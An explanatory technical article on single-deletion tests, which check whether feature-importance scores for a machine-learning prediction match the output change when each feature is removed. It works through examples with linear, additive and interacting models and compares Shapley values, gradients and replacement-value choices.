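# Single-deletion tests of feature-importance scores

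## What a single-deletion test is

A single-deletion test checks whether an explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction matches what the model does. The explanation is a list of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. A researcher removes each part on its own, reruns the model, and records how much the output changes. If the explanation is right, removing a part with a large score should change the output a lot, and removing a part with a score of zero should not change it.

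Here, a trained model is a fixed function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x), such as a house price or the probability that a photograph shows a dog. The input consists of features, the units that the explanation scores, such as columns of a table, pixels or patches of an image, or words or sentences of a text. An importance score is the number that an explanation gives to one feature of one input. The score applies only to that input, since income may determine the outcome of one loan application and make no difference to the next.

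Most models cannot run with a hole in the input. A model built for four columns needs four numbers, so removing a feature in practice means overwriting it with a replacement value, such as zero, the column's average or a grey patch. The output change for feature i is then

Δ_i = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced).

A positive Δ_i means that the feature raised the output, relative to the replacement value. A negative one means that it lowered the output.

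Different explanation methods can give different scores for the same prediction. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) point out that researchers rarely have the "true" influence of each feature to compare these scores with, so researchers use a "proxy notion of importance", the effect of removing the feature. The change in output is a direct measurement of the model, but researchers are assuming that it measures importance, and most arguments about the test are about that assumption.

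### The procedure

For a model with n features, the test runs as follows.

1. Pick an input x and the output to follow. For a classifier this is usually the probability of the class that the model predicted. Record f(x).
2. Run the explanation method on the same input and the same output, and record the n importance scores.
3. Settle on a replacement value for each feature before looking at any results.
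4. Replace feature 1, leave every other feature as it was, run the model, and compute Δ_1.
5. Put feature 1 back, and do the same for feature 2 and so on up to feature n.
6. Compare the n output changes with the n importance scores, usually by means of a correlation, and look separately at the features whose removal left the output unchanged.
7. Repeat all this for many inputs, and put a set of random scores through the same steps as a control.

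The *User guidelines* for Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, recommend the random control. They also warn that the results usually depend heavily on how the tester alters the input, whether and how the tester rescales the scores, and whether the scores keep their plus and minus signs. Two single-deletion tests of the same explanation can therefore disagree even if neither contains a mistake.

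A single-deletion test takes n + 1 runs of the model for an input with n features, whereas trying every combination of present and missing features would take 2 to the power n. With 20 features, that is 21 runs against just over a million. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels would need 50,177 runs if each pixel were a feature, which is one reason researchers who work with images tend to remove patches instead.

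### The two expectations

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) gave the test its name and usual wording in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of how researchers evaluate explanations. They searched the titles of papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, found 606, and kept the 361 that introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a machine-learning model. A third of the 312 papers that introduced a method supported it only with individual examples that looked convincing.

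The review sorts evaluation methods by the property they measure. It places single deletion under correctness, which means how faithfully an explanation reflects the model. Other authors call this faithfulness. Correctness in this sense doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right, since none of the seven steps above uses the true answer. If a model reasons badly, a correct explanation will describe that bad reasoning.

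Nauta and colleagues expect each importance score in a correct explanation to be "proportional to the shift in output distribution". If removing one feature moves the output twice as far as removing another, its score should be twice as large. They then restate this as a weaker requirement, that the feature with the highest score should cause the biggest change and features with low scores should cause no significant change. Scores of 100, 2 and 1 put three features in the same order as output changes of 3, 2 and 1, but are far from proportional to them. Published tests differ in which of the two requirements they check.

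The other expectation is that a feature whose omission has no effect on the output should have an importance score of zero. Nauta and colleagues call this the "null attribute" property and trace it to a 2018 paper by Labreuche and Fossier on explaining decision-aiding models. The property needs a careful definition, because removing a feature alone can have no effect on the output even when the feature matters in combination with others.

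### A worked example

Suppose that a lender's model rates loan applicants on four features: repayment record (x1), years in the current job (x2), existing debts (x3) and income (x4). The formula is

f = 3x1 + 2x2 − x3 + 0·x4.

Income is in the data but has a weight of zero. An applicant whose value on every feature is 1 gets a rating of 3 + 2 − 1 + 0 = 4. Removing a feature replaces its value with 0. The table gives the rating after each removal, the output change, and the scores from two rival explanations.

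| Feature | Rating with the feature replaced | Δ_i | Correct explanation | Faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment record (x1) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Years in job (x2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Existing debts (x3) | 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Income (x4) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The scores in the correct explanation exactly equal the output changes, but the test only requires them to be proportional. Scores of 30, 20, −10 and 0 would also pass.

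The faulty explanation fails on both counts. It ranks years in the job above the repayment record, although removing the repayment record changes the rating more, and it gives income half a point, although the formula doesn't use income. A summary statistic can hide these errors. The Pearson correlation between the faulty scores and the output changes is 0.89, because the scores for the two large positive contributions and the one negative contribution are roughly right. Step 6 therefore treats features that have no effect separately.

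The example is deliberately simple. Each feature adds its own term to the rating, so the output change from deleting it doesn't depend on the other features' values. The replacement value still matters. If the tester had used 1 instead of 0, every output change would have been zero, because the applicant's values were all 1 already.

### How it differs from similar methods

In incremental deletion, the tester removes features cumulatively, in order of their importance scores, and plots the model's output as a curve. If the explanation has found the features that the prediction depends on, removing the most relevant features first should make the output fall steeply, and removing the least relevant first should keep it high for as long as possible. The tester often reduces the curve to a single number, such as the area under it. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI)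 describes the main variants in its online catalogue of evaluation methods.

Incremental deletion on the lender's model, with the highest scores first, takes the rating from 4 to 1, −1, −1 and 0 under the correct explanation, and from 4 to 2, −1, −1 and 0 under the faulty one. The two curves differ only after the first deletion, because of the swapped features. The half point for income does not affect the curve, because income comes third in both orders. Incremental deletion uses only the order of the scores, not their sizes, so it cannot test whether scores are proportional to anything or whether an unused feature scores zero.

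Incremental deletion, unlike single deletion, shows how the model behaves with several features missing at once. Nauta and colleagues therefore say that it measures not only correctness but also whether the top-scored features are enough to account for the output, and how few of them it takes to change the decision.

Leave-one-out is easier to confuse with the test because the arithmetic is identical, but it is an explanation method. It computes Δ_i for every feature and uses those numbers as the importance scores; on images it is usually called occlusion. A single-deletion test therefore compares some other explanation with the leave-one-out explanation of the same prediction. Leave-one-out itself will always get a perfect score if the tester uses the same replacement values, so that score is no evidence in its favour. A method that deliberately departs from leave-one-out, for instance to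 share credit between features that work together, will score lower for doing what its designers intended.

The test also does not measure whether an explanation looks plausible to people. Many people would expect a lender to consider income, so the faulty explanation above may well look to them like the better of the two. Nauta and colleagues treat plausibility as a separate property, which they call coherence. They do so partly because Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that heat maps meant to explain an image classifier can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using any information about the classifier. Such a map looks sensible because the outlines fall on the object. Conversely, an explanation that looks absurd may accurately describe a model that has learned something absurd, and people cannot tell that case from a broken explanation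 method by eye.

An explanation can be faithful to a model without being useful to people. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), describes an experiment in which people studied a model's predictions together with explanations of them. In one task, telling huskies from wolves, they then had to guess what the model would predict for new images. In another, they had to classify leaves themselves. An explanation method's faithfulness score was a poor guide to how much it helped, and on both of these tasks the correlation was negative. Anyone who wants explanations that help people therefore has to test helpfulness directly.

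### Origins

Researchers removed features to explain predictions before they did so to test explanations. In 2008 Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed a leave-one-out method that explains a classifier's prediction by comparing it with the prediction the classifier would make without knowing one feature's value. They approximated this second prediction by averaging over the values the feature could have taken.

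Zeiler and Fergus (2013) brought the approach to image recognition in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. To test whether a neural network was locating the object in a photograph or relying on the surroundings, they slid a grey square across the image and mapped the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball in the same picture stayed visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

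They also used the grey square to check their paper's main contribution, a technique for picturing what an internal part of the network responds to. When the square covered the region shown in such a picture, the activity of that part fell, and they took this to validate the pictures. This is an early case of using deletion to test another kind of explanation, but the evidence was limited to three example images and no statistic. In one of them, a photograph of a car, the strongest internal response was to some lettering, while the network's final output depended most on the wheel, so the strongest internal response may not show what matters most to the output.

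The statistic first appeared in *Grad-CAM* (2016), by Selvaraju and colleagues, which introduced a popular way of drawing heat maps for image classifiers. The team needed a trustworthy reference explanation and chose occlusion, which masks patches of an image and measures how the output changes. Over 2,510 images, they computed the rank correlation between each method's heat map and those changes. Their two methods reached 0.254 and 0.261, against 0.168, 0.220 and 0.208 for three older ones. They concluded that their maps were more faithful to the model than those of the existing methods. The figures support that ordering, but even the best maps agreed only loosely with the output changes, since a perfect rank correlation is 1. The paper already treated faithfulness and human judgement separately, measuring people's reactions in other experiments.

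Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola then applied much the same test to tabular data. They removed features, recorded the drop in the probability of the predicted class, and correlated the drops with importance scores. The scores came from LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, and from their own network, which produces scores as part of its prediction. That network multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, so they could remove a feature by setting its coefficient to zero, without choosing a replacement value. They argue that this makes the test more reliable. It also gives their network an advantage, because the coefficient they delete is the score being tested.

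Single deletion remains less common than incremental deletion. Nauta and colleagues list ten papers that use single deletion, on subjects from satellite maps of poverty to recommender systems, and 31 that use incremental deletion. Serrano and Smith's 2019 study of attention in text models is on both lists. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a newer review, sets out a broader framework for evaluating explanations. The DFKI catalogue that accompanies it no longer gives single deletion its own entry, and instead lists it with tests that remove small groups of features, or disturb all features at random, and then compare the change in the output with the scores.

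## When importance scores should be proportional to the output change

In the lender's model, correct scores match the output changes because each feature adds its own term to the rating. In most models that need explaining, the effect of one feature depends on the values of others, so two reasonable definitions of importance can give different numbers for the same prediction. Whether a score should be proportional to Δ_i therefore depends on the model and on what the score is supposed to measure.

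### Additive models

A model is additive if its output is a constant plus a separate term for each feature:

f(x) = c + g1(x1) + g2(x2) + … + gn(xn).

The lender's formula is a linear model, in which each term is a weight times a value, w_i·x_i. Four common scores are the same on a linear model if they all use zero as the replacement value.

- The output change: replacing x_i with 0 deletes the term w_i·x_i and leaves the rest alone, so Δ_i = w_i·x_i.
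- Gradient times input: the gradient is the rate at which the output changes as x_i changes slightly. Here it is w_i, and multiplying by the feature's value gives w_i·x_i.
- Integrated gradients: this method moves the input in a straight line from the replacement values to the real ones, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance that the feature has moved. The gradient is w_i at every point and the distance is x_i − 0, so the score is again w_i·x_i.
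- The Shapley value: start with every feature replaced and put the real values back one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when its value goes back, averaged over all possible orders. In a linear model this change is w_i·x_i in every order. SHAP is based on Shapley values.

If the model is additive but nonlinear, gradient times input no longer agrees with the other methods. For f = x1² + x2 at the input (1, 1), removing either feature lowers the output by 1, and integrated gradients and Shapley values also give (1, 1). The gradient for x1 is 2, so gradient times input gives (2, 1).

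Additive models matter in practice because they often predict nearly as well as more complicated ones, as Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) note in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*. Some neural networks also behave almost additively. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) trained a shallow network to classify film reviews and found that each word contributed nearly independently of its context. All the explanation methods they compared were equivalent on that network. For models like these, a single-deletion test is fair to all the methods, and a score that fails it is flawed.

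### Raw gradients

Some explanations use the gradient without multiplying it by the feature's value. This raw gradient describes the effect of a very small change in the feature, which can be very different from the effect of removing it.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model of someone's capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar is much better spent on the second investment. Suppose the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. Removing the first would reduce the final capital by $105,000, and removing the second would reduce it by $10,000. The gradients rank the investments in the opposite order from the output changes, but both rankings are right, because the gradients measure how much the next dollar would add and the output changes measure how much of the final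 capital comes from each investment.

A gradient can also be zero for a feature that accounts for the whole output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), in which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients, gives an example with one feature, where the output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature increases and then stays flat. On the flat part, changing the feature slightly doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero, but removing the feature takes the output from 1 to 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input still gives zero. Integrated gradients gives the correct answer of 1, because it also averages over the part where the output rises.

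Raw gradients will therefore often fail a single-deletion test even when the software has computed them correctly. To check a raw gradient, a tester should change each feature slightly instead of removing it.

### Splitting the output into terms

For models that aren't additive, it helps to split the output into terms for single features, pairs, triples and so on. Let v(T) be the output when the features in a set T keep their real values and the others have their replacement values. If N is the set of all features, v(N) is the original output f(x), and Δ_i = v(N) − v(N without i).

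Now define a term d_S for each set of features S. The term for the empty set is v(∅), the output with everything replaced. The term for feature 1 alone is what it adds to that, d_1 = v({1}) − v(∅). The term for a pair is whatever the two features add together beyond their separate terms:

d_12 = v({1,2}) − d_1 − d_2 − v(∅).

Larger sets follow the same rule. To get d_S, take v(S) and subtract the terms of all smaller sets inside S. Written out in full, with |S| for the number of features in S,

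d_S = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T), summing over all sets T inside S.

Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends, and *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) explains their use in machine learning. By construction, v(T) is the sum of d_S over all subsets S of T. The order of a term is |S|, and terms of order 2 or more are the interactions.

The output change follows directly. The original output v(N) contains every term. The output without feature i contains only the terms whose sets leave i out. Subtracting one from the other gives

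Δ_i = Σ d_S, summing over all sets S that contain i.

For the Shapley value, look at a single term d_S and put the features back one at a time. The term appears only when the last member of S returns, and that member gets credit for all of it. Each member is last in the same fraction of the possible orders, 1/|S|, so on average each gets d_S/|S|. Adding up the terms gives

Shapley_i = Σ d_S/|S|, again over all sets S that contain i.

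Both scores use the same terms, but single removal assigns the whole term to every feature in a set, while the Shapley value divides it equally among them. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, call these the feature's full effect and partial effect, respectively. They also define a pure effect, which is d_i alone, the change from adding the feature when all others are missing.

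Shapley values can be proportional to the output changes even when features interact. If every non-zero term beyond the constant has the same order k, then Δ_i = k·Shapley_i for every feature. For example, x1·x2 + x1·x3 at (1, 1, 1), with zero as the replacement value, has only terms of order 2. Its output changes are (2, 1, 1) and its Shapley values are (1, 0.5, 0.5), so each output change is twice the Shapley value.

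Scores are generally not proportional to the output changes when a function mixes terms of different orders. For x1 + x2·x3 at the same input, the output changes are (1, 1, 1), but the Shapley values are (1, 0.5, 0.5) because x2 and x3 split the credit for their product, while x1 gets full credit for its own term. Mixed orders can still give proportional scores by luck or symmetry, as in x1 + x2 + x1·x2 at (1, 1), where the two features play identical roles.

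Gradient methods differ in the same way. For the product x1·x2·x3, the gradient for x1 is x2·x3, and multiplying it by x1 gives the whole product. Gradient times input therefore gives each feature full credit, as single removal does. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the line from zero, where all three features grow together, so it gives each feature one third of the product, as the Shapley value does. If the replacement value is zero, gradient times input equals Δ_i and integrated gradients equals the Shapley value for any sum of products in which no feature is raised to a power above one. Real networks are more complicated, but Ancona and colleagues found cases, including one network that recognised handwritten digits, where gradient times input followed single removal more closely than the other gradient methods did.

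The order of a term also depends on the replacement values. If the tester replaces both features with 0, x1·x2 at (1, 1) is a pure interaction. If the tester instead replaces x1 with 0.5 and x2 with 0, the function has a term of 0.5 for x2 alone and an interaction of 0.5. The output changes are then (0.5, 1), a ratio of 1 to 2, and the Shapley values are (0.25, 0.75), a ratio of 1 to 3. Changing the replacement value for x1 has therefore broken the proportionality, although the model is the same.

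### Three small models

The following three models use zero as the replacement value. With inputs of 0 and 1, the product x1·x2 acts as a logical AND, since the output is 1 only if both features are present. The maximum acts as a logical OR, since the output is 1 if either feature is present.

| Model and input | Non-zero terms | Output changes | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1·x2 at (1, 1) | d_12 = 1 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
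| max(x1, x2) at (1, 1) | d_1 = 1, d_2 = 1, d_12 = −1 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| max(x1, x2) + 0.1·x3 at (1, 1, 1) | d_1 = 1, d_2 = 1, d_12 = −1, d_3 = 0.1 | (0, 0, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) |

In the AND model, removing either feature reduces the output from 1 to 0, so the two output changes add up to 2. The Shapley values are each half as large as the output change and add up to 1. They are still proportional to the output changes, so the AND model causes no difficulty.

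In the OR model, removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, because the other feature is still present. Both are zero-effect features, but neither is a null attribute, since removing x1 after x2 changes the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley value of each feature is 0.5. No multiple of the output changes (0, 0) equals (0.5, 0.5), so the Shapley values fail the proportionality requirement.

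The third model adds a minor feature, x3, that works by itself. Removing x3 lowers the output by 0.1, which is more than removing x1 or x2 does. The output changes therefore rank x3 first, while the Shapley values rank it last. The Pearson correlation between the two lists is −1, the lowest possible value, even though the Shapley values are exactly right by their own definition. The correlation is also unstable here. If the coefficient on x3 were above 0.5 instead of 0.1, x3 would come first on both lists and the correlation would be +1, even though the scores and output changes for the two redundant features would stay the same.

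Image classifiers can behave like the OR model. Ancona and colleagues studied a network's response to a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients, unlike leave-one-out, gave high scores to the blank area in the middle of the digit. When pixels were removed cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked, the leave-one-out ranking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 removals the integrated-gradients ranking had the larger effect. They suggest that no single central pixel matters much, but several together do. A single-deletion test on that image would have favoured leave-one-out, which did not give the middle high scores.

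A tester can roughly check for such cases by running the model once more with every feature replaced. If the model has no interactions, the output changes add up to f(x) − v(∅). In the lender's model they do, since 3 + 2 − 1 + 0 = 4. In the three models above, the output changes sum to 2, 0 and 0.1, while f(x) − v(∅) is 1, 1 and 1.1. A mismatch proves that the model has interactions, but a model with interactions can also produce a match, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

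### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues proposed a property called sensitivity-n, which covers the removal of groups as well as single features. An explanation satisfies it if, for every group of n features, the features' scores add up to the output change from removing the whole group at once.

With n = 1, each score must equal Δ_i, which is stricter than proportionality. Scores of 30, 20, −10 and 0 for the lender's applicant would pass a proportionality test but fail sensitivity-1. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a review of mathematical definitions of faithfulness, likewise separates measures that compare relative sizes from measures that require scores to match the change in output exactly.

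Leave-one-out satisfies sensitivity-1 by construction. When n equals the total number of features, sensitivity-n requires only that the scores sum to f(x) − v(∅). Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy this version.

An explanation usually can't satisfy both sensitivity-1 and sensitivity-2. Sensitivity-1 fixes every score at Δ_i, and sensitivity-2 then requires the effect of removing any two features together to equal the sum of their separate effects. The joint effect is 1 in both the AND and OR models, but the separate effects sum to 2 in the AND model and 0 in the OR model. The Shapley values of (0.5, 0.5) match the effect of the joint removal in both models but not the effects of the single removals. Ancona and colleagues prove that the five methods they studied, four based on gradients plus leave-one-out, all satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear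 or behaves linearly on the task. They explain that one number per feature leaves too little freedom to describe interactions.

According to *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), no method meets the exact condition for all values of n, so researchers usually measure the degree of agreement with a Pearson correlation between the summed scores and the output changes. A correlation does not require the two to be equal, so for n = 1 the measure becomes an ordinary single-deletion test.

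Ancona and colleagues applied this version to image and text classifiers, using about a thousand inputs from each dataset and a hundred random groups of features for each group size. The groups ranged from one feature to about 80% of them. Leave-one-out necessarily did best for single features, but its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew in every experiment. Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients or a related method, DeepLIFT, for studying how features act together. A single-deletion test covers only groups of one feature, so the method that does best on it may do worse than others on larger groups.

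### Getting the order right

A weaker requirement is that scores rank the features correctly. Hama and colleagues studied when Shapley values do this, using the area under the curve for incremental deletion and for insertion, in which the tester adds features instead of removing them.

They prove that sorting features by Shapley value gives the best possible curve if the model is additive or is a strictly increasing function of an additive model. The second group includes logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get the log-odds and then converts them into a probability. The conversion is nonlinear, so the probability contains feature interactions of every order, but these don't change the ranking.

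The single-deletion order agrees with the Shapley order in these models too, because removing a feature that contributes more to the log-odds lowers the log-odds, and therefore the probability, by more. The sizes of the scores can differ, though. Suppose that three features contribute 3, 2 and 1 to the log-odds and that the log-odds are 0 when all three are missing. The table shows four sets of scores for this prediction.

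| Score | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output change in log-odds | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Output change in probability | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Shapley value for the probability | 0.226 | 0.176 | 0.095 |
| Integrated gradients for the probability | 0.249 | 0.166 | 0.083 |

The features are in the same order in every row, but removing the first changes the probability nearly eleven times as much as removing the third, while its Shapley value is only about 2.4 times the third's. The probability starts at 0.998, so removing one feature hardly changes it while the other two remain. If the tester measures the log-odds instead, the model is linear and all the methods give 3, 2 and 1. For a classifier of this kind, scores may fail to be proportional only because of the choice of output.

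With other kinds of interaction, even the order of the features can differ. Hama and colleagues give an example with three features whose separate terms are 3, 2 and 1, plus an interaction between the first two that lies between −2 and −1. If the interaction is −1.5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Switching the features over in that order gives an area of 11, but moving the second feature to the end gives 11.5, because the negative interaction takes effect only once both of the first two features are in place. The Shapley values split the −1.5 equally between those two features, whatever the timing. Hama and colleagues regard neither measure as wrong, because the two are defined differently. In their experiments on house prices and particle collisions, an approximation to Shapley values still gave the best curves overall.

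Checking only the order of importance scores can miss differences in their sizes, though. In *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026), three methods ranked the features of a price model identically and so all received a deletion score of 0.980, but they differed in how strongly they concentrated importance on a few features.

### Whether proportionality defines importance

Some researchers define a correct importance score as one that is proportional to the output change. Nauta and colleagues' wording of the test implies this definition. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) describes the effect of removing a feature as the notion of importance behind many explanation methods, including many that never remove features.

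The best argument for this position is that anyone with access to the model can measure Δ_i without first accepting a theory about how features should share credit. If researchers judged each score only by its own definition, tests could detect programming errors and poor approximations, but not a bad definition. People may also misread scores that aren't proportional to Δ_i. For example, someone who sees 0.5 for x1 and 0.1 for x3 may well conclude that losing x1 would change the output more, which is false in the third model above.

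Il Idrissi and colleagues question a defense often given for Shapley values, that they are the only scores that satisfy a short list of fairness conditions. The conditions come from the problem of dividing a payoff among players in a game, and they argue that these conditions give little justification for using the scores to explain models. Shapley values divide each term d_S equally, but any non-negative shares that add up to one would also distribute the total. This criticism doesn't make Δ_i the right score, though. The one condition they consider essential is that the scores add up to the quantity being explained, and output changes violate it in all three of the small models.

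The opposing view is that proportionality is a fair test only of scores meant to predict a single removal. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) provides much of the support for this view. It shows that 26 explanation methods all work by removing features, and that they differ in how they remove them, which output they follow, and how they summarise the results. Several of the summaries come from fitting an additive model to the outputs for different sets of present features. If the fit counts only the full input and the inputs with one feature missing, the scores are the output changes Δ_i. If it counts every set equally, the scores are Banzhaf values, which average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features. Another weighting gives the Shapley value. LIME also fits an additive model, with weights that the user can choose.

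The output changes from single deletions summarize n + 1 of the model's 2^n possible outputs, while each Shapley value summarizes all of them. Covert and colleagues prefer the Shapley value because single removal ignores interactions and can give near-zero scores to correlated features that matter a great deal together. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that when two methods disagree, the question of which one is correct is "usually ill-posed", because it amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers.

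The second position is stronger on whether proportionality works as a general definition of importance. In the third small model, x1 and x2 together contribute 1.0 of the 1.1 output, so a definition that gives both of them zero importance misses most of what the model does. However, this position also makes a bad explanation easy to excuse, because almost any failure could be attributed to interactions.

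A tester can check whether interactions explain why the scores fail to match the output changes. The difference between Δ_i and the Shapley value consists entirely of interaction terms, and computing all of these terms for a model with ten features takes only 1,024 runs. If the scores match the exact Shapley values but not the output changes, interactions explain the failure. If they match neither, something else is wrong. For larger models, a tester can estimate Shapley values by sampling random orders, with some error.

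Without such a check, a poor result is hard to interpret. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for a language model's internal features with the measured effects of disabling features. Most of the associations between the two disappeared after correction for the number of comparisons. SHAP did badly if measured effects define importance. Otherwise, some disagreement was to be expected wherever the features interact, though the result doesn't show how much of it came from interactions. The comparison also covers only one model, layer and task. The paper warns that finding no effect from disabling a feature is not evidence that no feature carries the effect, a warning that applies well to the OR model.

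### What to expect from each kind of score

The table assumes that the scores and the test use the same replacement values and follow the same output.

| Score | What it measures | What a tester can fairly expect |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | The effect of removing one feature | Equality with Δ_i, by construction |
| Gradient times input | The slope at the input, scaled by the feature's value | Equality for linear models with a replacement value of zero, and for sums of products without powers; no guarantee for other curved models |
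| Integrated gradients | A share of the total change between the replacement values and the input | Equality for additive models; the same order for smooth, increasing functions of a linear model; otherwise only a correct total |
| Shapley value | The average effect over all orders of adding features | Equality for additive models; proportionality if all terms have the same order; the same ranking for increasing functions of an additive model |
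| Banzhaf value | The average effect over all combinations of the other features | Equality for additive models; proportionality if all terms have the same order |
| LIME | The coefficients of a simple model fitted to altered inputs | Close agreement if the model is additive or the fit gives most weight to inputs with one feature missing |
| Raw gradient | The effect of a very small change | No fixed relation to Δ_i; small changes are the right test |
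| Any score presented to users as the effect of removing a feature | Whatever the method computes | Proportionality to Δ_i, whether or not the features interact |

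## How to remove one feature

The tester has to choose which units to remove and what to put in their place, and either choice can change which explanation does better.

### The unit

In tables, software often splits a categorical feature, such as occupation, into several yes-or-no columns. Replacing only one of these columns can leave an applicant with no occupation or with two, so the tester should replace them all together.

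In images, a single pixel is usually too small to test by deletion, because its neighbours carry almost the same information and overwriting it barely changes the output. Covert and colleagues removed pixels one at a time from images of handwritten digits, using a model trained to cope with missing pixels. The effect was negligible, and the resulting heat map was mostly noise. When the measured effects are noise, their correlation with importance scores is not evidence about the scores.

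Removing a patch of pixels changes the output more than removing a single pixel, and the test needs fewer runs. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so the test takes 197 runs instead of 50,177. If the explanation scores pixels, the tester adds up the scores within each patch.

Adding up the scores of grouped features can hide mistakes. Suppose the tester of the lender's model treats the repayment record and the years in the job as one feature, and removing both lowers the rating by 5. The correct explanation gives them 3 and 2, and the faulty one gives them 2 and 3. Both add up to 5, so the test does not detect the error. Contributions of opposite sign can also cancel, so a patch that contains strong evidence both for and against a class may look irrelevant.

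Some testers use superpixels, which are irregular segments of similar adjoining pixels. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) divided brain scans into 70 superpixels in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. Superpixels separate objects better than squares do, but a superpixel that follows a bird's outline still shows that outline after the tester fills it with grey.

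### The replacement value

The table lists the main options. "Runs" means runs of the model for each feature removed.

| Replacement | What the output change measures | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or another fixed value | The effect of having the real value instead of the fixed one | One run | The fixed value may carry meaning, or may equal the real value |
| Mean or median | The effect of differing from a typical input | One run | The mean may be a value that never occurs |
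| Blur | The effect of fine detail | One run | Colour and rough shape remain |
| Added noise | Sensitivity to random disturbance | Several runs | Positive and negative changes can cancel |
| Values sampled independently | The average effect of borrowing the value from another example | Many runs | Impossible combinations of values |
| Values sampled given the other features | What the feature adds to what the others already reveal | Many runs and a model of the data | Almost no effect for features that the others predict |
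| Generative infill | The effect of substituting plausible content | A generative model and at least one run | The infill can restore the evidence or add more |
| A model trained to accept missing inputs | The effect on a model that is used to gaps | Training, then one run | The test may no longer concern the original model |

The choice matters even for the lender's model, which has no interactions. In a linear model, replacing x_i with a value r_i gives

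Δ_i = w_i·(x_i − r_i).

With zero as the replacement, the applicant's output changes were 3, 2, −1 and 0. Suppose the tester uses the average applicant's values instead, which are 0.9 for repayment record, 0.2 for years in the job, 0.5 for debts and 0.3 for income. The output changes become 0.3, 1.6, −0.5 and 0. Years in the job now matters most, because this applicant's time in the job is much further from the average than their repayment record is.

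Replacing each feature with its average instead of zero raises the correlation for the faulty explanation from 0.89 to 0.92 and lowers it from 1 to 0.65 for the explanation that was exactly right with zero. Neither replacement is wrong. Using zero measures how much of the rating comes from each feature, while using the average measures how much each feature sets this applicant apart from the average.

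**Fixed values.** A fixed value takes little computation and is easy to reproduce, but it is rarely neutral. Setting an applicant's debts to zero makes them look like a safer borrower instead of hiding how much they owe. In images of white digits on black, replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing, so every background pixel is a zero-effect feature. Covert and colleagues point out that such pixels can be highly informative. The blank space at the top of a handwritten four distinguishes it from a nine.

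**Noise.** If a tester adds a random number e to feature i of a linear model, the output change is −w_i·e, whatever the feature's value was. If the noise averages zero, so does the output change for every feature, and only the change's typical size, which is proportional to the size of w_i, is informative. Adding noise therefore tests the raw gradient. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for incremental deletion on linear models in *Back to the Baseline*. With zero as the replacement, gradient times input, integrated gradients and leave-one-out give the best possible order. With added noise between 0 and 1, they conclude that raw gradients do. Their order for noise has the wrong sign, because such noise raises each feature by 0.5 on average and so gives an output change of −w_i/2, but they are right that the outcome depends only on the weights.

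**Sampled values.** Sampling a replacement from the data avoids having to choose a single fixed value. Suppose the output is x² and the feature is always either −1 or 1. Replacing a 1 with the mean, 0, changes the output by 1, although 0 never occurs in the data. Replacing it with a sampled value changes the output by 0, which is correct in that −1 and 1 give the same output. A value taken from a random example can still create an impossible combination, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

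Conditional sampling replaces a feature with values that fit the other features. This prevents unrealistic combinations, but a feature that the others predict well hardly changes when it is replaced. Covert and colleagues suspect that this is why removing single pixels had so little effect in their experiment on digit images. Conditional sampling also complicates the definition of a null attribute, because removing groups of features this way can give credit to a feature that the model never uses.

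Covert and colleagues compared these options on census data with 12 features, where the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. As a reference, they trained a separate model for every combination of features. For 256 people, explanations that used default values or sampled evenly over each feature's range were usually far from the reference. A surrogate, a second model trained to reproduce the original's predictions with features missing, gave the closest explanations on average, though it occasionally made large errors.

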